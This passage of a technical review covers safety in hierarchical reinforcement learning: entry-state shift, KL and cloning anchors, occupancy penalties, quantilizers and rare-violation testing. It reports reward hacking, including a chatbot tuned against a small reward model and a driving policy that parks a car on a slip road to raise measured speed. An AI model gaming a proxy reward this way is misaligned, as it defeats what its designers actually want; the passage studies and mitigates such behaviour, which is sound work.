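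Some of that drop is expected because the chance of a failure grows with each step. If every step succeeded 87% of the time and the robot stopped at its first failure, it would complete about 44% of a 12-step plan on average. The remaining gap suggests that the skills did worse when starting from the states that earlier steps left behind. However, the two scores aren't strictly comparable, because a vision-language model with human review judged the single skills, while one person scored the full runs from video and gave no credit for alternative plans.

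A skill can finish its own job correctly and still leave the robot somewhere unfamiliar to the next skill. For example, a robot may stop where it can see a can but not reach it. Rui and colleagues distinguish this from the small errors that build up as a cloned policy runs. It does not always lead to frequent failure. In *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026), reaching, grasping and lifting in sequence succeeded in 86% of runs.

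In *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger effect from starting position alone. They pretrained skills for simulated robots that always began at the same point, then froze the skills and trained a planner to reach random goals. In METRA, an existing method, each skill's input includes the robot's absolute coordinates. Their alternative filters out most of that information.

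| Robot | Skills | Success, fixed start | Success, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | METRA | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Humanoid | Filtered input | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Four-legged | METRA | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Four-legged | Filtered input | 0.78 | 0.35 |

Varied starts also make planning harder, but the filtered skills performed far better from the same starts, so much of METRA's drop probably comes from its skills. METRA's skills had learned movements that depended on where the robot stood in the room. Filtering creates a safety risk, because a filter that removes the surroundings from a skill's input might also remove a person's position.

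### A bound on entry-state shift

Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical limit on the damage in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They divide an environment into rooms and train skills that leave each room by a chosen exit while avoiding forbidden states. The published version, *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2025), uses the running example of a robot delivering a package through a warehouse full of forklifts and workers. The same skill can be safe from one entrance and lead to a forbidden state from another, so the best planner has to keep track of which entrance the robot used.

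Alongside each skill, training produces a simplified model of the room. The transition loss, L, measures how badly that model predicts the next state. The planner relies on these models to estimate each skill's chance of success. But training measures L with entry states that the designer chose, and the planner's choices produce different ones. In the worst case, Delgrange and colleagues warn, the loss in training and the loss in use might be unrelated. Their theorem rules this out under certain conditions:

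L_hierarchy ≤ L_entry + (κ/ξ) · average L_room

L_entry is the error in a learned model of the entry states, and ξ is the smallest chance, over all rooms and exits, that the robot neither leaves nor resets at a given step. The factor κ measures how much the entry states' probabilities shift between training and the planner. It is the largest ratio, in either direction, between a state's probability in training and its probability under the planner, raised to the power of the number of states.

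If the two distributions match exactly, κ is 1. Otherwise it grows extremely fast. A ratio of 1.01 in an environment with 1,000 states gives a κ of about 21,000. The folded posture in the workshop has a ratio of 2,000, and with only ten states κ would be about 10³³. The formula also requires training and the planner to use the same set of entry states, though their frequencies can differ. The theorem is therefore more useful as design advice than as a numerical guarantee. It supports starting training from every state that any planner might hand over, at roughly the rates expected in use.

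Delgrange and colleagues followed this advice in a grid world with moving adversaries, spreading the robot's entry positions evenly. With nine rooms and three lives, the robot reached its target in 70% of test runs. However, the model's estimate of the discounted chance of success, which gives slower successes less weight, was 0.43, while the value measured in the runs was 0.01. The transition losses were between 0.48 and 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the guarantee would have been too loose to use even with no shift in entry states.

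### Unusual skill inputs

A planner that outputs a continuous code z can choose values the skill never received in pretraining. Park and Levine (2023), in *Predictable MDP Abstraction for Unsupervised Model-Based RL*, warn that a planner might find "adversarial" codes that take the robot into unfamiliar states. They train several networks to predict the result of each code and subtract a penalty from the reward when the predictions disagree. Every method they compared used this penalty, so their results do not show how often a planner would find such codes without it. They also observe that the penalty stops only short-term departures from familiar states, so a code that looks harmless now can still make the robot lose its balance later.

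Designers can restrict the codes instead. *ASE* (2022), a method for simulated characters, rescales every code to unit length before the skill receives it, so no code is larger than those in pretraining. *From Simple to Complex Skills* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2025) lets its planner send only seven commands to a frozen skill that turns an object in a robot hand: six rotation directions and a stop. The planner also outputs a correction that the robot adds to the skill's action. The correction helps on the new task, but a KL penalty on the skill would not cover it, so a designer who wants to limit the robot's actions has to measure the divergence after adding the correction.

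Restricting codes does not prevent unfamiliar combinations of code and state. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Igl, Shah and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a traffic light. The light is red in half the recordings and green in the other half, and drivers stop at red and go at green. During training, an encoder summarises each whole recording, including what happens next, as a code that can mean just "stop" or "go". A skill that follows the code and ignores the light then reproduces every recording perfectly.

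In use, the future is unknown, so something else has to choose the code. If the choice is random, the car runs half of all red lights, although no driver in the recordings ran any. A planner trained to save time could run all of them by choosing "go" at every light.

An anchor would not correct this fault, because the reference skill also drives on when given a red light and the code for "go", so the KL divergence between it and the tuned skill is zero. The workshop arm could have the same fault if every quick placement in its recordings was made when nobody was near. A person within reach and the code for a quick placement would each be ordinary inputs, but the skill would never have been trained on the two together.

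Igl and colleagues correct the problem during pretraining by also running the skill with randomly drawn codes and training it to produce behaviour that a second network cannot distinguish from the recordings. The second network can detect driving through a red light, so the skill learns to respond to the light.

How much protection a skill can offer depends on how it turns codes into actions. In *Latent Space Policies for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Hartikainen and colleagues (2018) make this mapping invertible, so that every action has a code that produces it. The planner can therefore reach any action by choosing the right code. This helps it solve new tasks, but it also means that freezing or anchoring the skill rules out no actions.

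### New orders of skills

With six skills, there are 30 ways to follow one skill with a different one, and 1,296 sequences of four calls. Recordings usually cover only a few of these. In the workshop recordings, "place" may always have followed "pick up", which leaves the arm folded over the bench. If the planner learns to call "place" after "hand over", the arm starts stretched out towards a person.

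*ManiSkillFormer* (2026) gives an example of an early choice causing trouble two skills later. A robot pours from a cup by grasping, moving and rotating it. If the robot grips the rim from above, the grasp succeeds, but the later rotation cannot produce a pouring motion. In *UniCross* (2026), a robot hand was worse at turning objects within its grip after carrying them, because it then started with the palm facing downwards or diagonally downwards. The single-skill test had included other starting positions as well.

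*Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested frozen skills in new orders. A language model planner chose among the skills using written descriptions of what each skill's behaviour depends on and where it should work. In 16 tasks that skipped or reordered skills, or switched between them in new conditions, the robot succeeded 8 times with the descriptions and twice without them. In one success, the planner had to return a container that was still full, although the skill's description covered only empty ones. Because the described behaviour did not depend on the contents, the planner correctly inferred that the skill would still work. The same inference would be dangerous if the contents mattered to a safety rule, such as keeping hot liquid level.

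### States the planner stops visiting

Tuning can also move a skill away from states it used to handle. A KL penalty on the states it visits now does not protect its behaviour in the old ones, as in a state coverage gap. The damage appears when the planner returns to those old states, perhaps because someone has blocked its new route.

Cloning buffers and EWC still protect the skill in states the planner has abandoned. But they weight states by how often they occurred in the old data, so they give only weak protection when the planner moves into states that used to be rare. A designer who expects the planner to abandon some states and move into rare ones needs one anchor on stored states and another on current ones.

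*Humanoid Horizon* (2026) trains all stages of a long task in parallel, so a robot learning the last stage keeps practising the first. This maintains performance on stages that earn reward, but it would preserve a safety rule only if the reward or an anchor covered that rule.

### The feedback loop

In co-training, changes to the planner still affect the skill, but changes to the skill also affect the planner. If tuning increases a skill's reward, the planner calls it more often. The skill then supplies more of the training data and receives more updates, which can increase its reward again.

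Suppose a planner with a KL penalty starts by calling "place" 10% of the time, as its skill prior does, and each round of tuning raises the skill's advantage over the alternatives, A, by the share of calls that "place" received. The planner's best policy reweights the prior by exp(A/α₁), where α₁ is the planner's temperature, here 1. The planner then calls "place" 17% of the time after 5 rounds, 40% after 10 and 94% after 15. Because the share grows slowly at first, a designer who checked only the early rounds might see little cause for concern.

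The loop also weakens some anchors relative to the reward signal. As the skill's share of calls rises from 10% to 94%, the reward signal for changing the skill grows about ninefold, while a cloning loss on a fixed buffer stays the same. A KL penalty computed on current states grows along with the reward signal.

If the extra reward comes from speed, each turn of the loop makes the arm faster and gives it more occasions to move fast. The gain need not come from breaking a rule, though, and the same loop also improves useful skills. These figures illustrate a mechanism, and the evidence for it in real systems is indirect, mainly the instability seen when both levels learn at once.

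*Discovering Temporal Structure* describes a feedback loop that instead keeps skills out of some states. Some planners learn where a skill works by recording where it has succeeded. If a skill fails in some state early in training, the planner becomes less likely to call it there again. The skill then gets no practice there and never improves, even if a little more would have made it work.

Part of the coupling can be avoided. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) trains each skill on an objective that excludes what the planner and the other skills do after it finishes, so the skill's targets move less when the others change. But the planner still decides where each skill starts, and the objective doesn't reward a skill for leaving the robot in a good position for the next one, so the robot that gripped the cup by its rim would still receive full reward for the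 grasp.

### A shortcut past people

Suppose the workshop planner finds a shorter route that runs past people. The share of states with a person in reach rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5. An expected-cost constraint on fast motion would not rule out the route itself, because going near people is allowed.

In the cloning buffer, a person is still within reach in 1 of every 10,000 samples. Under the earlier assumptions (one extra unit of reward for moving fast and a cloning weight of 0.5), the effective penalty near people is c = 0.5 × 0.0001/0.2 = 0.00025, and the best policy moves too fast there 99.98% of the time. Drawing half the samples from a separate buffer of states near people raises c to 1.25 and lowers the chance of moving too fast to about five in a million.

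That protection has a narrow margin. If people were in reach in 30% of states instead of 20%, c would fall to 0.83 and the chance would jump to 17%. Once c drops below 1, the extra reward outweighs the cloning penalty for the first violations, so a designer who chose the sampling rate for the old route would have had no warning of the jump.

EWC has the same problem. In its importance estimates, states near people still make up 1 in 10,000, while the reward's pull on the weights that matter in those states has grown 2,000-fold. Those weights settle 2,000 times as far from their pretrained values as before, as long as the quadratic penalty stays accurate and the reward rises steadily with speed.

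A KL penalty computed on current states reflects the change, because a batch of 2,000 steps now contains about 400 with a person in reach, up from one such step in every five batches. But if training adjusts the penalty to meet an average KL of 0.1 nats, and ordinary states need none of it, the whole allowance can go to states near people, which gives 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 nats in each. By the earlier two-outcome formula, the arm can then move too fast in those states up to about 5% of the time.

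| Anchor on "place" | Weight on states near people | Chance of moving too fast there | Violations over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, sampled as in pretraining | 1 in 10,000 | 99.98% | 1 in 5 |
| Cloning, half from a separate buffer | 1 in 2 | 5 in a million | 1 in a million |
| KL on current states, 0.1-nat average | 1 in 5 | Up to 5% | Up to 1 in 100 |

On the old route, the KL allowance was loose enough to permit a violation every time a person was in reach. On the new route, the same allowance sets a much tighter limit in each of those states, but the arm is near people so much more often that the total rate of permitted violations rises from 1 step in 10,000 to 1 in 100. With a fixed temperature instead of a KL target, the best policy near a person would be the same on both routes, and violations would rise 2,000-fold from the added exposure alone.

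### Anchoring the planner too

The most direct response is to hold the planner near its own reference, as Hao and colleagues do in Skill-Critic. In the feedback model, suppose the gain from tuning "place" levels off at 2 units of reward. A planner with a temperature of 1 ends up calling the skill 45% of the time. Raising the temperature to 4, which holds the planner closer to its reference, reduces that to 15%.

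However, a penalty on the planner's choices is a poor measure of where those choices lead. Suppose the skill prior gives the turn towards the shortcut a probability of 1 in 1,000. Always taking that turn adds a penalty of ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, at one decision. The planner can then follow the prior exactly, with no further penalty, because the prior's usual choices are fine in the new area. Averaged over a run of 100 decisions, the penalty is 0.069 nats per decision, which is within a target of 0.1.

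Limiting the planner's total KL for the whole run to 0.1 nats would work much better. By the same two-outcome formula, the planner could then take the shortcut in at most 3.7% of runs, but it would also have little freedom to learn anything else. A penalty on state visitation would measure the shift in visited states directly. If the prior already favours the shortcut because the recordings come from a workshop where the aisle was empty, anchoring the planner offers no protection.

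### Learned entry conditions

A designer can instead forbid the planner from calling a skill where it is likely to fail, using an entry condition that specifies the states in which the skill may start. *LISPR* (2020) learns such conditions by training a network to predict whether a skill will succeed from a given state.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish the states in which a skill works from the states its description covers. If the description includes states where the skill fails, the planner will call it there, whereas a description that is too narrow makes the planner miss useful calls. The first error is far worse for a safety rule, so the description should be deliberately narrow.

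Testing a skill from its old entry states can mislead the planner about where the skill will work. Jiang and colleagues' system tested each skill from the starts in its demonstrations and gave the planner the results. On a task that involved uncovering and inserting a peg, with objects in new positions, the system succeeded in 8 out of 8 cases without this testing and 1 out of 8 with it. The test results had led the planner to choose a skill that did not work well in practice over one that did. On the other four tasks combined, success rose from 13 to 19 out of 32 with testing. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each case was run once and the tested version also had an extra policy for each skill, but the peg result shows that a ranking of skills from familiar states can reverse in new ones.

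An entry condition goes out of date whenever tuning changes the skill. Success is also the wrong label for training a predictor of safety violations, because an arm that moves too fast near a person usually still places the object. The predictor must be trained on examples of violations, which a careful skill rarely produces.

Even with a good condition for starting a skill, the robot must still work out what to do when that condition is not met. Rui and colleagues made their check stricter, so that the robot could not start a grasp until the object was within arm's reach. The stricter check detected 12 more bad handovers and triggered 25 more attempts to move into position, but it rescued only one task. Most failures remained because the robot's skills could not move it into a suitable position from where it was.

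Other systems try to repair the entry state. *SkillWeave* (2026) samples several short action sequences from the current skill and picks the one that ends closest to the next skill's demonstrated starts. Because every sequence comes from the skill itself, its behaviour stays familiar, and a time limit stops the search if no suitable state is within reach. *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (2026) waits until progress stalls, then calls a separate skill to put the scene back in order. That suits a dropped object better than a hard constraint such as a speed limit, because moving too fast does not look like a stall and the violation has already happened by the time recovery begins.

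### Refreshed buffers and training on the planner's states

Adding states from the new route to the cloning buffer keeps the buffer's state frequencies current. Islam and colleagues found that cloning the tuned skill's own recent actions lets the pretrained behaviour fade, so the actions to imitate should come from the frozen reference. The old states should stay in the buffer, or it will no longer preserve the pretrained behaviour in states the planner has stopped visiting.

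Matching the new frequencies brings c back only to 0.5, so the best policy still moves too fast near people half the time. The designer also has to oversample states near people or raise the penalty's weight. Fresh states help EWC even less. Recalculating its importance estimates on the new route raises the estimate for the arm's caution near people to 2,000 times its previous value, but the estimate for the choice between approaching the shelf from the left and the right is still about a million times larger than the one for caution.

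The reference's actions may also be wrong in states it never encountered. In the folded posture, for example, training on a perfectly refreshed buffer would teach the tuned skill to keep swinging too fast in 5% of calls.

Correcting that fault requires training the skill to behave differently in the states the planner now produces. *Humanoid Horizon* starts each later stage of a task from realistic handover states rather than fixed substitutes. Jiang and colleagues let neighbouring skills share the recordings around each handover, so each skill gets some training in taking over early. This gives a similar benefit without new data.

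Both methods aim at success on the task. If speed earns reward and violations carry no penalty, extra practice near people will teach the workshop arm to move fast near people. The reward for practice from those starting states has to include the rule, and the anchor has to be loose enough there for the skill to depart from a faulty reference. The starting states also depend on the current planner. After its next update, the planner may hand over to the skill in different states, so the designer has to keep collecting new starting states until the planner stops changing, then measure the violation rate again on the final planner's handover states.

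## Penalties on visited states and stricter measures of distance

Keeping the planner's choices close to the reference policy's does little to limit which states it reaches, because a small change in action can greatly change which states follow. A penalty on the visitation distribution addresses this by comparing how often the tuned and reference policies visit each state. Designers can also replace KL with a measure that is more sensitive to rare events.

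### Small changes in action, large changes in state

Suppose the workshop robot starts in an empty bay. Under its reference policy, it has a 1% chance at each step of moving to a bay with people in it, where it stays for the rest of the run. Tuning raises that chance to 2%. The KL divergence at each step in the empty bay is only 0.004 nats, but with a discount of 0.99, the share of discounted time spent near people rises from 50% to 66%. With chances of 0.1% and 0.2% and a discount of 0.999, the divergence falls to 0.0004 nats, but the share rises by about the same amount.

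Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used an environment of this kind in *Correlated Proxies* to prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement on the designer's true goal. For each penalty the proof covers, there is an environment where some policy beats the reference on the penalised objective but does worse on the true goal. They saw the same effect in a simulated diabetes patient. A policy trained to save money on insulin usually gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy, yet the patient's glucose typically went far outside the healthy range.

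The visitation distribution μ(s,a) is the share of discounted time that a policy spends taking action a in state s. Every expected cost is an average over μ, up to a constant factor, so a policy with nearly the same μ as the reference has nearly the same expected cost for any bounded cost function. Writing d(s) for the share of time spent in state s, the KL divergence between two visitation distributions splits in two:

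KL( μ ‖ μ₀ ) = KL( d ‖ d₀ ) + E[ KL( π(a|s) ‖ π₀(a|s) ) ]

The first term measures how much the distribution of visited states shifts, which action penalties and per-state trust regions both leave out. The second term is the usual penalty on actions, averaged over the states the tuned policy visits. In the earlier example of the shortcut past people, the first term is at least 1.34 nats, although the shortcut added only 0.069 nats per decision to the planner's penalty. Limiting the first term to 0.1 nats would have kept the share of visited states with a person in reach below about 2.3%, instead of 20%.

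### Estimating the divergence with a discriminator

A designer can read action probabilities straight from the policy network, but visitation also depends on how the world responds. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore estimate it with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the tuned policy's experience from the reference's. Its output d̂(s,a) minimises

E_μ[ ln(1 + e^(−d̂)) ] + E_μ₀[ ln(1 + e^d̂) ]

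The first term pushes the output up on samples from the tuned policy, and the second pushes it down on samples from the reference. For a single state and action, setting the derivative to zero gives μ₀·e^d̂ = μ, so the ideal output is ln(μ/μ₀). Averaging d̂ over the tuned policy's samples then gives the KL divergence. Averaging e^d̂ − 1 over the same samples gives the chi-squared divergence, χ², which uses the probability ratio instead of its logarithm.

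The full algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), repeats four steps: it collects runs from both policies, trains the discriminator, subtracts a penalty from the reward at every step of the runs, and updates the policy with PPO. The penalty is λ·d̂ for KL and proportional to λ·e^d̂/√χ² for chi-squared, where λ is the penalty weight. Because the penalty is part of the reward, the policy can learn to avoid an ordinary-looking action that leads to unusual states many steps later.

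### Tests on reward hacking

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties against reward hacking. A policy hacks its reward when it scores well on an imperfect training reward, the proxy, but does worse on the true goal than the reference policy, which they call the base policy.

| Environment | Proxy reward | True goal | Base policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway merging | Average speed of all cars | Short journeys | Clone of a standard model of human driving |
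| Pandemic control | Leaves out political cost | Includes political cost | Clone of hand-written and real government strategies |
| Glucose control | Gives priority to the cost of insulin | Low health risk | Clone of a standard insulin controller |
| Chatbot | Score from a small reward model | Score from a much larger one | Language model fine-tuned on example answers |
| Tomato-watering grid | Also pays for standing where all tomatoes look watered | Tomatoes actually watered | Policy trained on the true goal, with 10% random actions |

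The unpenalised policy parked a car on the motorway slip road. Traffic on the main road sped up, while the cars behind the parked one waited forever.

The next table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the motorway and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Motorway | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
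|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no tuning | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on visitation | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared on visitation | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
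| True reward, no penalty | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Action and visitation penalties are equivalent for the chatbot because each text can arise from only one sequence of tokens, so it has no separate visitation results. Visitation penalties mattered most for glucose, where they recovered most of the possible gain and action penalties gave none. On the motorway, an action penalty alone prevented nearly all the damage. A version that compared only states did best on the pandemic task (−10.24 with KL) but worse on the motorway.

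Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty weights using the true reward, which a designer doesn't have in practice. The scores depended heavily on this choice. With KL on actions, raising the weight from 0.0001 to 0.00025 improved the motorway score from −45.72 to −1.33. But a heavier penalty is not always safer. With chi-squared on visitation, raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.05 lowered the glucose score from −47.5 to −113.3, well below the base policy's score. None of the tasks involved a hierarchy or a hard constraint.

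### The guarantee and its assumption

The theorem behind the chi-squared penalty assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r above zero over the states and actions the base policy visits. It also assumes that the tuned policy never does anything the base policy never does. Measuring each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of the reward concerned,

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

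The proof starts from the standardised proxy minus r times the standardised true reward. Under the base policy, this difference has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from one distribution to another can change a mean by at most √(variance × χ²). Rearranging gives the result.

If the right-hand side is above zero, the true reward has improved. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that sometimes no policy can bring the right-hand side above zero, even when some policy improves both rewards.

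The theorem is weak for safety rules because the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward is barely affected by violations that the reference policy almost never commits. Suppose the true reward is the proxy minus 1,000 of the proxy's standard deviations for each violation, and the reference breaks the rule on one step in ten billion. Then r is 0.99995. A designer who estimated r from runs without a violation would get exactly 1, and would then set the penalty weight to zero, because the theorem makes it proportional to √(1 − r²).

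### One rare event under three measures

One step in ten billion is the workshop reference's own violation rate, averaged over all states. Call this rate q and the tuned policy's rate p. A limit of 0.1 allows very different values of p depending on the measure:

- **KL:** p·[ ln(p/q) − 1 ] ≈ 0.1, as in the earlier calculation for a single state.
- **Chi-squared:** p²/q ≈ 0.1.
- **Ratio cap:** p ≤ q·e^0.1, if no state and action may become more than e^0.1 times as common.

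The last column of the table applies the same limits to an ordinary choice between two equally likely options.

| Measure | Highest violation rate per step | Increase over the reference | Highest share for one of two equal options |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.6% | 59 million times | 72% |
| Chi-squared | 0.0003% | 32,000 times | 66% |
| Ratio cap | 1.1 in ten billion | 1.1 times | 55% |

The last column shows that equal limits are not equally strict overall. To allow the same 72% as KL, the chi-squared limit would have to be 0.19 and the ratio cap 1.44. The highest violation rates would then be about 4 in a million for chi-squared and 1.4 in ten billion for the ratio cap, so most of the difference comes from how each measure treats rare events. At its original limit, chi-squared still permits about three violations in a million steps, while a hard constraint would permit none.

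### Quantilizers

The quantilizer is based on a ratio cap. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it for goals that leave out something the operators care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and pursues that goal regardless of whether it causes a crash.

As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains, a quantilizer ranks the reference's options by the known reward, keeps the top share q and picks among those in their original proportions. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

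expected cost ≤ (expected cost under the reference) / q

The workshop reference has about a one in 10 million chance of a violation in a run of 1,000 steps. Picking from its best 10% of runs raises that to at most one in a million, even if every violation earns enough extra reward to land in the top 10%. *When to use quantilization* reports Taylor's proof that, for a given cap, no other strategy earns more of the known reward.

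The cap has to apply to whole runs or to visitation, because ratios for individual actions multiply over a run. With a cap of e^0.1 on each action's ratio, a 100-step path could still become e^10 (about 22,000) times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for problems with a finite number of states.

Carey shows that the guarantee needs a limit on how much the unstated part of the goal can add to the reward. A safety rule meets this condition because breaking it only subtracts reward. In his experiments on three simulated tasks, quantilizers outperformed agents that maximised the proxy, but only one, on a hopping robot with q = 0.01, was clearly better than plain imitation. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was a pinball game, the only task where the guarantee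 applied. His quantilizers were networks trained to clone the highest-scoring recordings, and the cap holds only for the exact distribution, not for a network's approximation of it.

### When no penalty weight works

A penalty on visited states helps only if some penalty weight discourages the harmful policy without also discouraging the desired one. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) checked whether such a weight exists in four small grid worlds. It compared a frozen safe reference policy with one policy trained on the proxy and another trained on the true reward. The table shows the share of ten seeds in which at least one weight ranked the desired policy above the other two.

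| How the policies chose actions | Penalty on visitation | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomato watering | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to exponentiated value | Square root of chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| In proportion to exponentiated value | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Best action, with 5% random choices | Square root of chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
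| Best action, with 5% random choices | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose the frozen policy earns a proxy reward of 10, the desired policy 14 and the hacking policy 30. If the desired policy is at a distance of 1 from the reference and the hacking policy at 2, the desired policy beats the frozen one only if the penalty weight is below 4, and beats the hacking one only if the weight is above 16, so no weight works. If the hacking policy were at a distance of 6, any weight between 3.2 and 4 would work.

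The test ranks three fixed policies without training any with the penalty, so it doesn't show whether training would find a fourth policy that improves a little without hacking. Opryshko and colleagues also ran it to support their own method, which screens each new experience before the agent learns from it. But the underlying difficulty is real, and it helps explain why Laidlaw and colleagues did so well on their own tomato task. Their base policy there was trained on the true goal, with some random actions mixed in, so it was already close to the desired behaviour.

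A skill that must learn something new may have to move far from the reference. Suppose a new task requires the workshop arm to be in a certain posture 20% of the time, and the reference uses that posture in 1 step in 1,000. The limit must then rise to 0.88 nats for KL, about 40 for chi-squared or a factor of 200 for the ratio cap. If the policy used that allowance for fast motion near people instead, it could break the rule on 4.6% of steps under KL, 0.006% under chi-squared and 1 in 50 million under the ratio cap. The stricter measures still protect better, but none of the three measures distinguishes a useful new posture from a dangerous one. For a Gaussian skill with a fixed standard deviation, a ratio cap on actions rules out any shift in the mean, because the ratio grows without limit in the tail.

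### Estimates where data are rare

Stricter measures depend most on the probability ratio in the states where it is hardest to estimate. The largest batch in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments was 100,000 steps, and a batch of that size from the workshop reference has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a violation. The discriminator therefore cannot learn from the data whether the reference's violation rate is one in a million or one in ten billion, although the chi-squared penalty would differ by a factor of 10,000. The tuned policy's violations are also hard to detect. A chi-squared limit of 0.1 allows a rate of three in a million, at which 73% of such batches would contain no violations.

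In the glucose task, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the discriminator's output was close to the exact log ratio. To keep training stable, however, they capped the penalty on any single step and dropped the highest and lowest 1% of values when estimating χ². With the cap, a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty that should grow without bound. Dropping the extreme values can remove all evidence of a violation that occurs on less than 1% of steps, so a designer could not use that χ² estimate to monitor rare violations.

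In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that ORPO's policies still visited states and actions that the reference rarely or never did, because the discriminator received too few updates in each round. Training the discriminator for longer cut these visits substantially. They also trained policies against the worst reward that has an assumed correlation with the proxy, which improved worst-case returns. Since this can make a policy too cautious, one version considers only rewards built from a list of known features. Its advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features missing from the list.

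On the pandemic and glucose tasks, Liu and colleagues detected no visits outside the reference's experience under any method. They caution that the discriminator may have missed rare events, and they leave the problem open. Their bound on its error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data. The bound is also an average over the reference's visits, so it guarantees very little about states the reference almost never reaches.

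## Testing anchored skills in their worst states

A skill can have a low average divergence from its pretrained version and still break a rule in rare states. The training data may contain no violations, so designers have to test for them separately. Random testing takes an enormous number of trials to find rare violations, so researchers have developed ways to search for dangerous states and, for some systems, to prove that none exist.

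### What clean trials can show

Suppose a skill has probability p of breaking a rule in each independent trial. The chance of N trials without a violation is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

which is about 5% when pN = 3, hence the 95% upper limit of 3/N after a clean record. If one trial contains a violation, the limit rises to about 4.7/N. No finite number of trials brings it to zero, as a hard constraint requires.

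Starting trials in states where the rule applies reduces the number needed. In the workshop, the overall violation rate is the share of states with a person in reach multiplied by the chance of a violation in those states. If a person is in reach in 1 of every 10,000 states, an overall limit of one violation in a million allows a 1% violation rate near people. 300 clean trials near people are enough to support that rate, instead of 3 million ordinary trials.

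That result depends on the planner. If a new route puts people within reach in 1 state in 5, the same 300 trials support an overall limit of only 1 in 500, and a limit of one in a million would take 600,000 clean trials near people. Even after 300 clean trials, the skill's violation rate near people could still be almost 10,000 times higher than its reference's.

The trials also have to be independent and varied. If a person stays within reach for 100 steps, 300 consecutive steps may cover only three visits. If the arm's elbow is folded in 1% of the states near people, 300 random starts have a 5% chance of including none of those states.

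Tests of robot skills often use far fewer trials. Jiang and colleagues tested skills from the starting states in their demonstrations, and some tasks had only twelve demonstrations. Twelve trials without a failure would support an upper limit of 22% on the failure rate.

Passing a test is weak evidence about conditions outside it. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pushed a simulated four-legged robot in four standard ways, including steady pushes and sudden impacts. The robot did not fall in 1,000 trials, which puts the upper limit on its fall rate at 0.3% for pushes of those kinds. They then trained a second network to choose the pushes, with the same maximum force, and it made the robot fall every time. The results can both be correct, because the first measures how often the robot falls under random pushes and the second is close to a worst case.

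### Importance sampling

Importance sampling tests dangerous states more often than they occur, then corrects for having done so. Let P(x) be the frequency of starting state x in normal use. The designer

- chooses a test distribution Q(x) that favours risky states,
- runs the skill from N states drawn from Q and records C = 1 for each violation and 0 otherwise,
- multiplies each C by the weight P(x)/Q(x) and averages the results.

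The estimate equals the true violation rate on average, provided Q gives some probability to every state in which a violation could occur.

Suppose a designer runs 10,000 trials of the workshop arm and starts half of them with a person in reach. Each trial that starts with a person in reach has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Ten violations near people give an estimated rate of 10 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in 5 million. Random testing would need about 5 million trials to find a single violation at that rate.

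The designer can reuse these trials when the planner changes. If people are now within reach in 1 of every 5 states, the weight of each trial near a person becomes 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the same ten violations give a rate of 1 in 2,500. This works as long as the mix of states near people stays the same. Otherwise the designer needs the new frequency of each kind of state, and more trials for any kind missing from the original test.

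Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the best test distribution. Let f(x) be the chance of a violation from state x. The variance of the estimate depends on Q only through

Σ P(x)² · f(x) / Q(x)

Minimising this while the probabilities Q(x) add up to one gives Q(x) proportional to P(x)·√f(x). If two equally common states have violation rates of 1% and 0.01%, the designer should test the first state ten times as often as the second.

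### Learned failure predictors

The designer does not know f(x), and a skill that rarely fails produces too few failures to estimate it. Uesato and colleagues had this problem with a simulated humanoid that, after 300,000 training episodes, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. They solved it by training a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting state and the robot's stage of training. The network learned from falls earlier in training, when the robot was less stable.

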